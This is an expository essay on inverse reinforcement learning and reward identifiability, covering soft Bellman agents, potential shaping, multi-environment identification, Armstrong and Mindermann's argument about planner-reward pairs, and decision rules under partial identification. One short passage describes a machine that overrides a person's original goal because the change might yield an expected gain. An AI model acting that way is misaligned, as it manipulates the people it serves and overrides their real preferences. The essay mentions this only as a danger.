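An agent that follows the soft Bellman equations takes every action with some probability, so its action frequencies show how strong its preferences are. If it had a zero reward and a choice of two buttons, it would press each one half the time. If it presses the green button 80% of the time, a zero reward doesn't fit its behaviour.

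The equations also give every reward that does fit. At a temperature of 1, taking logarithms in the equation for π and substituting the one for Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy π and the dynamics, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. To see why, pick any number V(s) for each state and use the formula to define r. Then

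log Σ exp(r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)]) = log Σ π(a | s) exp(V(s)) = V(s),

because the action probabilities add up to 1. The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so they are the agent's true values under r, and its policy under r is π.

The policy in the earlier four-door example had too few numbers to determine the reward because the values of V are free. One number per state stays undetermined, however many actions there are.

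Setting V to zero everywhere gives r = log π, so each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this as a starting point for finding other rewards. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability therefore has a reward that fits it. Unless observers restrict the reward, they can't use behaviour in one environment to rule out that an agent is following the soft Bellman equations.

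*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also analyses Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose noisily, like soft agents, but value each action as though they will act optimally afterwards. The policies of Boltzmann-rational agents constrain V as little as those of soft agents do.

### Potential shaping

Two rewards that fit the same soft policy can differ only by a term of the form

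Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)],

where Φ gives a number to each state. Adding a term like this is called *potential shaping*. Along any path, the added amounts come to

Φ(s₀) − βΦ(s₁) + βΦ(s₁) − β²Φ(s₂) + … = Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the value at the starting state. All policies gain the same amount, so none overtakes another.

Economists had reached this result much earlier. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in the economists' model with hidden bonuses and penalties, any two reward functions that produce the same choices differ only by such a term.

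Suppose the agent presses green 80% of the time in both rooms. A reward of 1.39 for each green press could explain this. So could a reward of 1.54 for every step that begins in the library, whichever button the agent presses.

| Room and button | Likes the button | Likes the library |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kitchen, red | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, green | 1.39 | 0 |
| Library, red | 0 | 1.54 |
| Library, green | 1.39 | 1.54 |

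Setting Φ to 1.54 for the library and 0 for the kitchen turns the button reward into the library reward. Starting in the library then adds 1.54 to the reward. Pressing green leads to the library, so it subtracts 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, which cancels the reward for the button.

### When the environment changes

The two explanations predict the same behaviour only while the buttons work as before and the agent discounts the future at the same rate.

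| Change | Green presses if it likes the button | Green presses if it likes the library |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A quarter of presses lead to the wrong room | 80% | 67% |
| Half of presses lead to the wrong room | 80% | 50% |
| Someone swaps the wiring | 80% | 20% |
| β falls to 0.5 | 80% | 68% |

The best advice also changes. After the swap, an agent in the kitchen that keeps pressing green collects 13.9 in total if it likes the button, but nothing if it likes the library. If it keeps pressing red, the totals switch.

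As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, it doesn't matter which of these rewards is used to compare policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any reward that fits the known policy, including log π, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. The effect of the swap doesn't contradict this theorem, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In the two rooms, it would subtract 1.39 when the agent arrives in the library, and it would still cancel out after the swap. The library reward in the table instead subtracts 1.39 when the agent presses the green button, which is equivalent only under the old wiring.

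Skalse and colleagues treat a reward's dependence on the next state as a separate source of ambiguity. Behaviour reveals at most the average of such a reward over the states that an action can lead to. Rewards for impossible transitions can be anything, and a change in the dynamics may make those transitions possible. They also show that ambiguity carries over to anything computed from the same data. Since an observer can't tell from the policy whether the agent likes the button or the library, they can't tell from the policy's feature averages either, even with a better algorithm.

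### Watching the agent in several environments

What does help is to see the agent after the change. Suppose it presses green 80% of the time with the original wiring and 50% of the time after the swap, in both rooms. Let g be the extra reward for pressing green and ℓ the extra reward for being in the library. Being in the library rather than the kitchen is worth exactly ℓ, because both buttons lead to the same places from either room. The log-odds of pressing green are therefore

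g + 0.9ℓ = log 4 with the original wiring

g − 0.9ℓ = 0 after the swap.

The solution is g ≈ 0.69 and ℓ ≈ 0.77, so the agent likes both the button and the library.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general, if they differ in the right way. The reward must be the same in both, but the dynamics or the discount factor can differ. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as using another potential in the second, the observer can't tell the original reward from the shaped one. Constant potentials always do this, so the reward is identifiable only up to a constant.

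Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the matrices

I − β₁P_a and I − β₂P′_a

side by side, where P and P′ are the dynamics of the two environments, and stack the results for all actions. With n states, the stack has 2n columns. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2n − 1. In the two rooms, the rank is 2 if nothing changes and 3 if someone swaps the wiring, which is what the test requires.

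Ordinary pairs of environments can pass the test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed when they differed only in how often moves had unintended results, or only in the discount factor.

A deadline can have the same effect as a second environment. If there is no reward for the final state, an agent gains nothing from where its last move takes it. An agent that likes the green button will still press it 80% of the time, but one that likes the library will press each button half the time. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies a reward that stays constant until the deadline.

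Perfectly optimal agents reveal less about their rewards in each environment, so Amin and Singh let the observer design many environments. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to a valuable square and passes through another square on the way. The observer can't tell whether that square is worth anything without moving the walls so that the agent has to choose between the two.

An observer with complete control over the dynamics can first find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can test all the states at once and halve the uncertainty each time, so about 27 environments are enough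 to value 1,000 states to within 1%. The reward's actual scale remains unknown. With a soft agent, the observer can recover the scale too, but only by assuming a temperature.

### What more environments cannot reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards can't be recovered, however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. If the agent enjoys sunshine, that enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it never affects the agent's choices. Not knowing about this enjoyment is harmless unless someone gives the agent control of the weather.

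In one of their simulations, wind pushed an agent around a grid. The researchers never fully identified the reward, but after observing agents under four different wind distributions, they could compute the right policy for any other. They give a second rank test for whether the right policy in a new environment can be computed without fully identifying the reward. It checks whether observing an agent there would reveal anything about the reward that the earlier environments hadn't.

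The unknown constant can also matter. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent may move from one place to another because it likes the destination or because it dislikes where it was. If the agent has to keep moving between a library and a kitchen, both explanations predict the same behaviour, but they may predict different behaviour if someone adds an exit to a state worth nothing. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the two rooms wouldn't change how the agent moves between them, but could make it prefer leaving to staying once there is an exit.

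### Assumptions that narrow the set

An observer with only one environment can rule out some rewards by assumption, commonly that rewards depend only on the state. In the two rooms, this excludes any reward for pressing a button, so the agent must like the library. The agent's behaviour could also refute the assumption. No state-only reward would fit if the agent pressed green 80% of the time in the kitchen but only 60% in the library.

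Even when rewards depend only on the state, an observer can't always recover them from the policy. For environments where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, Cao and colleagues link two states if the agent can reach either of them in one move from some shared state. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

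The building with four doors fails this test. From A the agent can go to B or C, which links B and C. From B it can go to A or D, which links A and D. From C and D it can only go to A, so nothing links B and C to A and D. As a result, adding 1 to the rewards at B and C and subtracting 0.9 from the reward at A doesn't change the policy. The agent can reach B and C only from A, and it always goes to one of them next, so the deduction at A offsets the bonus that follows, whichever it chooses.

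Economists usually assume instead that they know the reward for one reference action in each state. John Rust did this in a well-known 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, where the reference action was replacing the engine, with a cost that the model specified. Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this identifies all the other rewards. If the reference action a₀ has a reward of 0, the formula for r becomes

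V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + βE[V(s′) | s, a₀],

which has only one solution. In the two rooms, taking red as the reference gives V = 1.61 + 0.9V in both, so V is about 16.1. Substituting this back into the formula gives a reward of 1.39 for pressing green.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation, not a restriction. That is fair for describing behaviour in the same environment, since the model can still fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. But setting the reward for red to 0 in both rooms assumes that being in the library has no value of its own. If the agent likes the library, the observer will predict 80% green presses after the swap instead of the correct 20%.

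*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this approach to any weighted average of the rewards in each state, which helps when there is no natural reference action or the agent rarely takes it. But the problem remains. Setting the average to zero in each room gives 0.69 for green and −0.69 for red, and again leaves no value for the library.

Assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features can work better, because it uses knowledge about what the agent might care about. Rolland and colleagues tried this with a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest but can't control changes in its productivity. Observing the firm under two levels of uncertainty gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 required. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the three weights exactly.

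We can also prefer a simple reward. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that may change over time, and look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, keeping the reward constant for as long as some constant reward fits, and always finds the smallest number of changes. Preferring fewer changes makes sense for an agent whose goals are stable. If the agent presses green 80% of the time right up to its last move, a constant liking for the button explains that without any changes, whereas a constant liking for the library doesn't fit.

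Choosing the simplest reward narrows the options less when the reward is constant and there is no deadline. In the two rooms, six rewards fit the policy with two nonzero entries, and none fits with fewer. These six include both liking the button and liking the library.

### How many observations does it take?

In practice, an observer has to estimate the policy from a finite record. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft agents whose reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that, with n recorded trajectories, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many trajectories therefore roughly halve the error. They also prove that no method can do substantially better when the model is correct and the outcome of every action is certain.

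The error measure counts combinations of weights more heavily the more they affect behaviour. A combination that doesn't affect behaviour isn't counted, so the error can shrink to zero while the observer still doesn't know whether the agent likes the button or the library.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to select one of the rewards that fit the policy, and prove how quickly an estimate approaches it. They are clear that this doesn't remove the ambiguity. More data brings the estimate closer to the selected reward, which may not be the agent's own.

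The number of observations needed depends heavily on how different the two environments are. Suppose the agent likes the library, and the observer wants to estimate ℓ with a standard error of 0.1. If the second environment has swapped wiring, about 390 presses in each environment are enough. If the only change is that 1% of presses lead to the wrong room, the reward is still identifiable by the rank test, but the difference in log-odds is only a hundredth as large, so the observer would need 10,000 times as many presses, or about 3.9 million in each environment.

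## Can Occam's razor recover the goals of an agent that makes mistakes?

Recovering a reward from a known policy requires an assumption about the planner. People make too many kinds of mistakes for anyone to know their planner exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't solve this problem by inferring the planner and the reward together and choosing the simplest combination that fits the policy.

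Their observer knows how the environment works and which action the agent takes in every state. A planner p can be any function from rewards to policies. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the agent's policy π if

p(R) = π.

Every reward R belongs to some compatible pair, because R can be paired with a planner p that outputs the agent's policy π whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

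### Five explanations of a wrong turn

Suppose the agent in the building with four doors goes left at A, B and D, and right at C. At every door, the left passage is the shorter way to the canteen. The agent wants to reach the canteen, but it confuses the two passages at C. We can represent its goal as a reward of 1 for each left turn, and its planner as taking the better turn everywhere except at C.

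The table gives this pair and four others that produce the same policy. The last column shows how closing the right-hand passage at C would affect the agent.

| Planner | Reward | Closing the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better turn, except at C | 1 for each left turn | Helps |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for every turn | Makes no difference |
| Takes the better turn | 1 for each turn the agent takes | Harms |
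| Takes the worse turn | −1 for each turn the agent takes | Helps |
| Takes the worse turn, except at C | −1 for each left turn | Harms |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. The *indifferent* planner has the four turns built in, so the agent needs no goal. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and is rewarded for doing exactly what the agent does, so the agent never makes a mistake. Reversing both the greedy planner and its reward gives an agent that hates every turn it takes and always picks the worse turn. The last row reverses the true pair in the same way, which gives an agent that wants to avoid the canteen and succeeds only at C.

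In the building with two rooms, seeing the agent in a second environment helped because the observer knew the planner. It doesn't help here, because an indifferent planner can have all the agent's turns built in, even if π covers every building the agent could ever enter.

A helper who can't rule out any reward may do a lot of harm. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between its expected total reward and the best possible total. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that, for any policy, some reward makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. The worst regret possible is M − m, where M and m are the best and worst totals under the reward R with the largest gap between them. A policy that earns V under R has a regret of M − V. Under −R, the best total is −m and the policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M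 − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m.

For example, suppose a helper has to close one passage at C and doesn't know which turn is worth 1 and which is worth 0. Whichever passage the helper closes, the agent may lose 1. If the helper tosses a coin, the agent loses 1/2 on average whichever turn is worth 1, and no other method has a better worst case.

### Why the simplest pairs don't help

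Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't overcome this no free lunch result, although it does overcome many others. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R).

The proof goes from an arbitrary compatible pair to a degenerate one in two steps:

1. Apply the planner to the reward. This gives the policy π and takes only a short instruction.
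2. Build the degenerate pair from π. For the indifferent planner, this means storing π as the planner and adding a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, it means giving a reward of 1 to whatever π does and adding the instruction "take the action with the highest reward".

If the extra instructions take at most c bits, then for every compatible pair (p, R) and every degenerate pair D,

K(D) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

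This includes the simplest compatible pair, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum complexity. Another short instruction reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. Applying it twice restores the original pair, so the complexities of any pair and its reverse differ by at most c bits.

These instructions have to be short in the chosen language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the constructions adds more than c bits, and they leave the choice of how small c should be to intuition. As with other uses of Kolmogorov complexity, someone could design a language in which the true pair can be written in one bit. But in ordinary programming languages, each of these instructions takes a few lines at most.

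The inequality limits how much a simplicity prior can favour the true pair over the degenerate ones, because c stays the same however complicated the agent is. The degenerate pairs can still be improbable. The prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so if c is 20, it could favour the true pair by about a million to one. For the reversed pair, the difference in length is probably close to zero, since "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are about equally long in most languages.

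An observer describing the agent's choices at the doors has to write "except at C" in either the planner or the reward, and the phrase is equally long in both places. In the true pair it is part of the planner, so going right at C is a mistake. In the greedy pair it is part of the reward, so the agent prefers to go right there.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of complexity. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner, and limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex doesn't help either, because a planner can ignore the reward at A and B and be greedy at C and D. Counting running time would penalise the greedy pair if it had to run π once for every possible action, but a planner that can read the reward's code can find π inside it and run it only once.

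### Is the true pair more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair also requires the true pair to be much more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture that it is, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. By the "true" pair they mean one that matches human judgements about what is rational, and formally defining such a pair would solve much of the problem.

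One of their arguments is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include the size of this bias for each product, but the greedy pair doesn't, because it counts nothing as a mistake.

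But any compatible pair must contain the policy in some form, and much of that information may already be in the policy, so what matters is how much a reasonable pair adds. The paper cites disagreements between people. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational answer in some choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore takes information that isn't in the policy.

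This argument is weaker than it seems. If there are 1,024 reasonable pairs and singling one out takes 10 extra bits, each pair has 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without those bits, but together the pairs have all of that weight. The extra bits matter only if a helper needs one particular pair and the others would lead to bad decisions.

Their remaining argument is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and haven't found one. That is some evidence, but the shortest description of a policy may still include a goal. For example, the shortest description of a chess program's moves may be that it searches for checkmate. If human behaviour is like this, the true pair is also nearly as simple as possible. Simplicity would then fail to separate it from the degenerate pairs, which is a smaller problem than favouring them.

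### What would weakness and entropy choose?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't apply weakness or entropy to planner-reward pairs, so the following analysis is original and not a result from their paper.

If the extension of a pair is the set of behaviours it permits, all compatible pairs are equally weak, because they all produce the same policy. Maximising the entropy of the policy doesn't distinguish between them either.

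We could instead count the goals that a planner leaves open. If a goal is a preferred turn at each door, there are 16 goals. Once the policy is known, the indifferent planner fits all 16, while each of the other planners in the table fits only one. By this measure, the least specific explanation is the planner that ignores reward. An observer who chooses it concludes that the agent could want anything, which is safe but doesn't help someone trying to assist the agent.

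The indifferent planner has this advantage only if we ignore the policy built into it. There are 16 indifferent planners, one for each plain policy, so picking the one that fits takes 4 bits. A prior that counts those bits gives that planner 1/16 of the greedy planner's weight, which exactly cancels the advantage of leaving 16 goals open.

Spreading probability evenly over all compatible pairs is no better. For any one goal, a compatible planner must output the observed policy, but it can output any of the 16 policies for each of the other 15 goals. Every goal therefore has 16¹⁵ compatible planners and a probability of 1/16, the same as before the observer saw anything.

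Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by fixing the planner in advance. Even then, log π is one of the rewards that fit, and it is a probabilistic version of the greedy pair's reward for doing what the agent does.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or a preference for simplicity. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, cover which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

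Two such assumptions rule out all but the true pair in the table of five. They are that the agent wants the same turn at every door, and that it gets what it wants more often than not. But suppose the agent goes right at C to visit a friend. Its behaviour is the same, so the two assumptions still select the same pair, but that answer is now wrong and the greedy pair is closer to the truth.

Looking inside the agent may provide better evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that his cards are better. These opposite goals both explain the call. If we could read her algorithm, we would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would need to know which part of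 the algorithm represents winning, and that is hard to identify in a human brain.

The ambiguity is dangerous if a machine can change people. For example, it could make someone flawlessly pursue an easy new goal. The person's behaviour could then mean that they are rational and have a new goal, or that the machine has overridden their original goal. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the first explanation, making the change may produce an expected gain.

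### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption isn't enough, because an agent that minimises the reverse of its reward also behaves consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

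They tested this on simulated agents in random mazes of 14 by 14 squares. One agent was optimal, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Another six were noisy versions of these. They inferred each agent's reward, computed the best policy for it, and measured how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed.

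| Method | Reward, average of 12 agents | Reward, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact planner, not learned | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes a noisy agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learns from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
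| Network, learns without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Shah and colleagues say that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. This is true for the optimal agent, where the exact planner led by about 10 percentage points. But averaged over all the agents, both learning methods did much better than the exact planner, which earned less than 9% for two of the noisy agents.

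The last row is close to a demonstration of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without an assumption that the agent is nearly optimal, the network predicted its moves better than any other method did, and learned almost nothing about its goal. (Several moves are often equally good, which is why the exact planner could recover the goal but predict so few moves.)

Learning can find a bias that recurs across tasks, but the agent's confusion occurs only at C. If the observer knows that the agent wants to turn left at A, B and D, the agent's behaviour at those doors suggests that it takes the better turn. If the observer assumes the same at C, they will conclude that the agent wants to go right there. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and their experiments used no human data.

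### Comparing the agent with random policies

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed giving a goal more credit when few random policies would serve it as well as the agent's does. *PreDCA*, an explanation of a plan by Kosoy for aligning AI, gives the probability of a goal U as

P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / P(a random policy serves U at least as well as the agent's).

A goal loses one bit for every bit in its description, and gains one each time the share of equally good random policies halves.

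This works well against some of the rival explanations at the doors. All 16 plain policies do equally well under a reward of zero, so that explanation gains nothing. If the agent wanted to avoid the canteen, 15 of the 16 would do at least as well as its own policy, compared with only 5 if it wanted to reach the canteen.

The reward for doing exactly what the agent does is harder to exclude, because only 1 policy in 16 scores as well on it. A commenter on *PreDCA* objected that if all action sequences are equally likely, the formula may imply that a person's goal is to act exactly as they do. Suppose an agent wants to turn left at each of 100 doors but mistakenly turns right at every tenth one. The table uses the earlier description lengths of 10 bits for "always left" and 25 bits for the rule that includes the right turns.

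| Goal | Cost of description | Gain from rarity | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left turns | 10 bits | 56 bits | 46 bits |
| Exactly the turns the agent takes | 25 bits | 100 bits | 75 bits |

The wrong goal is ahead by 29 bits, because the agent's mistakes follow a pattern that is cheap to describe.

The reply is to make simple policies more likely in the random draw. If a policy with an n-bit description has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, neither goal is ahead any longer. The wrong goal gains only 25 bits, which the length of its description cancels out. But the true goal gains at most 10 bits, because the policy "always left" achieves it better than the agent does and has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰.

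The method is more promising for a goal that is simple to state but hard to achieve, such as checkmate when policies have limited computing time. Without a limit, "search every possible game and play the best move" is a short description of perfect chess, so one version of Kosoy's definition includes computing time in a policy's complexity.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* adapts the formula and compares its assumptions to those of Shah and colleagues, who assume that the agent plans consistently and is nearly optimal. The formula is therefore another way to add a normative assumption. The researchers implemented it only for very small sets of goals and policies. They don't know which priors to use, and expect to need experiments to determine how much weight to give simplicity compared with competence.

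Another commenter on *PreDCA* gave an example where that balance matters. People may promote happiness, defined as certain chemical states in the brain, about as well as they promote what they would value if they were much wiser. The chemical definition is simpler, so the formula ranks it higher.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most researchers choose a standard planner and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. No error is harmless if the observer assumes a perfectly optimal agent. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent is safer, because the inferred reward still gives the right optimal policies if the real agent is always most likely to take the best actions. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the temperature.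 The agent that confuses the passages at C doesn't meet even the looser condition, because its most likely turn there is the worse one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, and 1 if they are opposites. If the observer has the discount factor or the environment's dynamics even slightly wrong, no method based on the standard planners can guarantee a distance below 0.5. If there are small errors in the observed policy, methods that assume a soft or Boltzmann-rational agent can't guarantee a distance below 1.

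For example, suppose the agent in the two rooms likes the green button, presses it 80% of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward that fits the observer's model gives about 248 for each green press and −277 for each step in the library. These large numbers almost cancel at 0.89, but at the true discount factor of 0.9 they imply the agent should press green only 20% of the time.

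A reward of 1.56 for being in the library also fits the observer's model, and at the true discount factor it predicts 80.2% green presses. A small error in the discount factor is therefore much less serious if the observer can rule out extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must be among those that remain.

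Mistakes can also be informative when the observer knows what kind they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

More recent work focuses more on beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an AI system might do in a new situation when its behaviour so far fits several models of the world. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that if a model leaves out relevant facts, the inferred reward can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs and constraints. For example, someone who has never heard of a road may appear to dislike it.

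*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people whose biases affect how they learn, and proposes intervening because observation alone can't identify those biases. At door C, the observer could put up a sign showing which passage is shorter. If the agent then starts going left, the natural explanation is that it had been mistaken about which passage was shorter. But an indifferent planner could also be built to go right without a sign and left with one, so the observer still has to assume that the sign changed what the agent believed and not what it wanted.

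## Is it better to choose one hypothesis or keep all that fit?

An observer who can't tell whether an agent likes the green button or the library can keep both hypotheses. Manski argues that when several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists should report all of them, and people should consider them all when making decisions.

Manski mainly criticises Ockham's razor. Its defenders seldom define "simple", and Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature and society, as when particles make up planets or people make up firms. Manski also asks whether choosing the simplest hypothesis helps people make good decisions, and has found no answer in the philosophy of science.

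Learning theory offers a partial answer. It limits how often a predictor from a small class will be wrong, which matters to anyone who acts on predictions. But its guarantees cover only cases like those in the sample, so they don't help when two rewards fit an agent's whole policy and differ only after someone changes the wiring. In that case, a preference for weak hypotheses is just as hard to defend against Manski's question. Maximum entropy is easier to defend, because its worst-case argument starts from every distribution that fits and derives a forecast from a stated aim, to limit the greatest expected loss.

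### Report a range, then decide

Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Suppose a camera at door C works on 80% of the agent's visits, and the agent goes left on 70% of those. On the remaining visits, it may have gone left anywhere from never to every time. Its overall rate of left turns is therefore between 56% and 76%, and more visits with the same faulty camera won't narrow the range.

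Researchers often assume that missing cases resemble the recorded ones, which here gives exactly 70%. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions like this. A weaker assumption, that the rate on the missing visits is within 20 percentage points of the recorded rate, gives a range of 66% to 74%. This range is less precise than 70% but easier to believe.

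A range doesn't determine which action to take, so Manski adds a decision rule as a separate step. For example, the agent from the two-room building is moving, and a helper has to choose its new room. The helper thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent's reward is for pressing buttons and a 40% chance that it is for being among books. The first two columns of numbers give each room's value to the agent under each reward.

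| Room | Likes buttons | Likes books | Average | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buttons only | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 7 |
| Buttons and a few books | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Books and one button | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 5 | 5 |

A helper who considers only the more probable reward will choose the room with only buttons. A helper who averages over both rewards will choose the mixed room. Under the *maximin* rule, the helper chooses the room with the best worst case, which is the room with books and one button. Under *minimax regret*, the helper measures how far each room falls short of the best room for each reward, then chooses the room whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is again the mixed room.

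The room with the highest average depends on the prior. It is the room with only buttons if the chance that the agent likes buttons is above two-thirds, and the room with books and one button if that chance is below one-half. Every rule that uses both rewards would reject a room worth 7 and 3, because the mixed room is better whichever reward is true.

These rules also need a common scale for the two rewards, and the agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine one. Adding 5 to every number in the books column wouldn't change how the agent ranks the rooms, but it would give the mixed room the best worst case. Doubling that column instead would make the room with books and one button the choice under both the average and minimax regret. The helper who considers only one reward avoids this problem only by ignoring what happens if that reward is wrong.

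If a decision covers many people, it may be possible to treat some differently from others. Suppose treatment A cures between 50% and 60% of patients, and treatment B between 40% and 80%. A planner using maximin would choose A. If everyone must have the same treatment, a planner using minimax regret would choose B, because B's cure rate can fall at most 20 percentage points short of A's, while A's can fall 30 points short of B's. If patients can be given different treatments, a planner using a formula Manski derived in 2009 would give B to 60% of them and A to the rest, which reduces the greatest possible shortfall to 12 points.

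### Sets of rewards

Most methods for inferring rewards pick an arbitrary reward that fits the agent's behaviour and then plan as if it were the true one, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025).

Other work tries to estimate the *feasible set*, which contains every reward that fits. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as postponing the choice of reward. An observer with only fixed recordings may not be able to learn the feasible set exactly. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore studies two sets, one contained in the feasible set and one containing it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports a proof that these are the tightest such sets that can be learned.

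Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* in 2007. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward R and updates it with

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π π_R(a | s),

where π_R is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with reward R, and the product runs over the observed actions. If two rewards produce the same policy, their products are always equal. The helper who starts at 60–40 between buttons and books will still be at 60–40 after a million presses with the original wiring. The method keeps track of this ambiguity, but the prior alone determines how the probability is divided.

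Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1. In a later paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli prove that such a prior can favour some policies over others before anyone has seen any behaviour. Suppose a left turn leads to one room, a right turn leads to a choice of two, and the agent cares only about which room it ends up in. If the three rooms' rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the best room is on the right with probability 2/3. The prior therefore predicts a right turn with that probability, even though it favours no room over another.

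Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that gives every relevant policy equal weight in the environment where the observer watched the agent. They also prove that minimising the average loss over a set of rewards amounts to planning with the average reward. Under their prior, the average reward for an optimal agent is 1 for each action it takes and 0 for the alternatives, in the states it visits. For a soft agent, it is log π, up to scale and an added constant.

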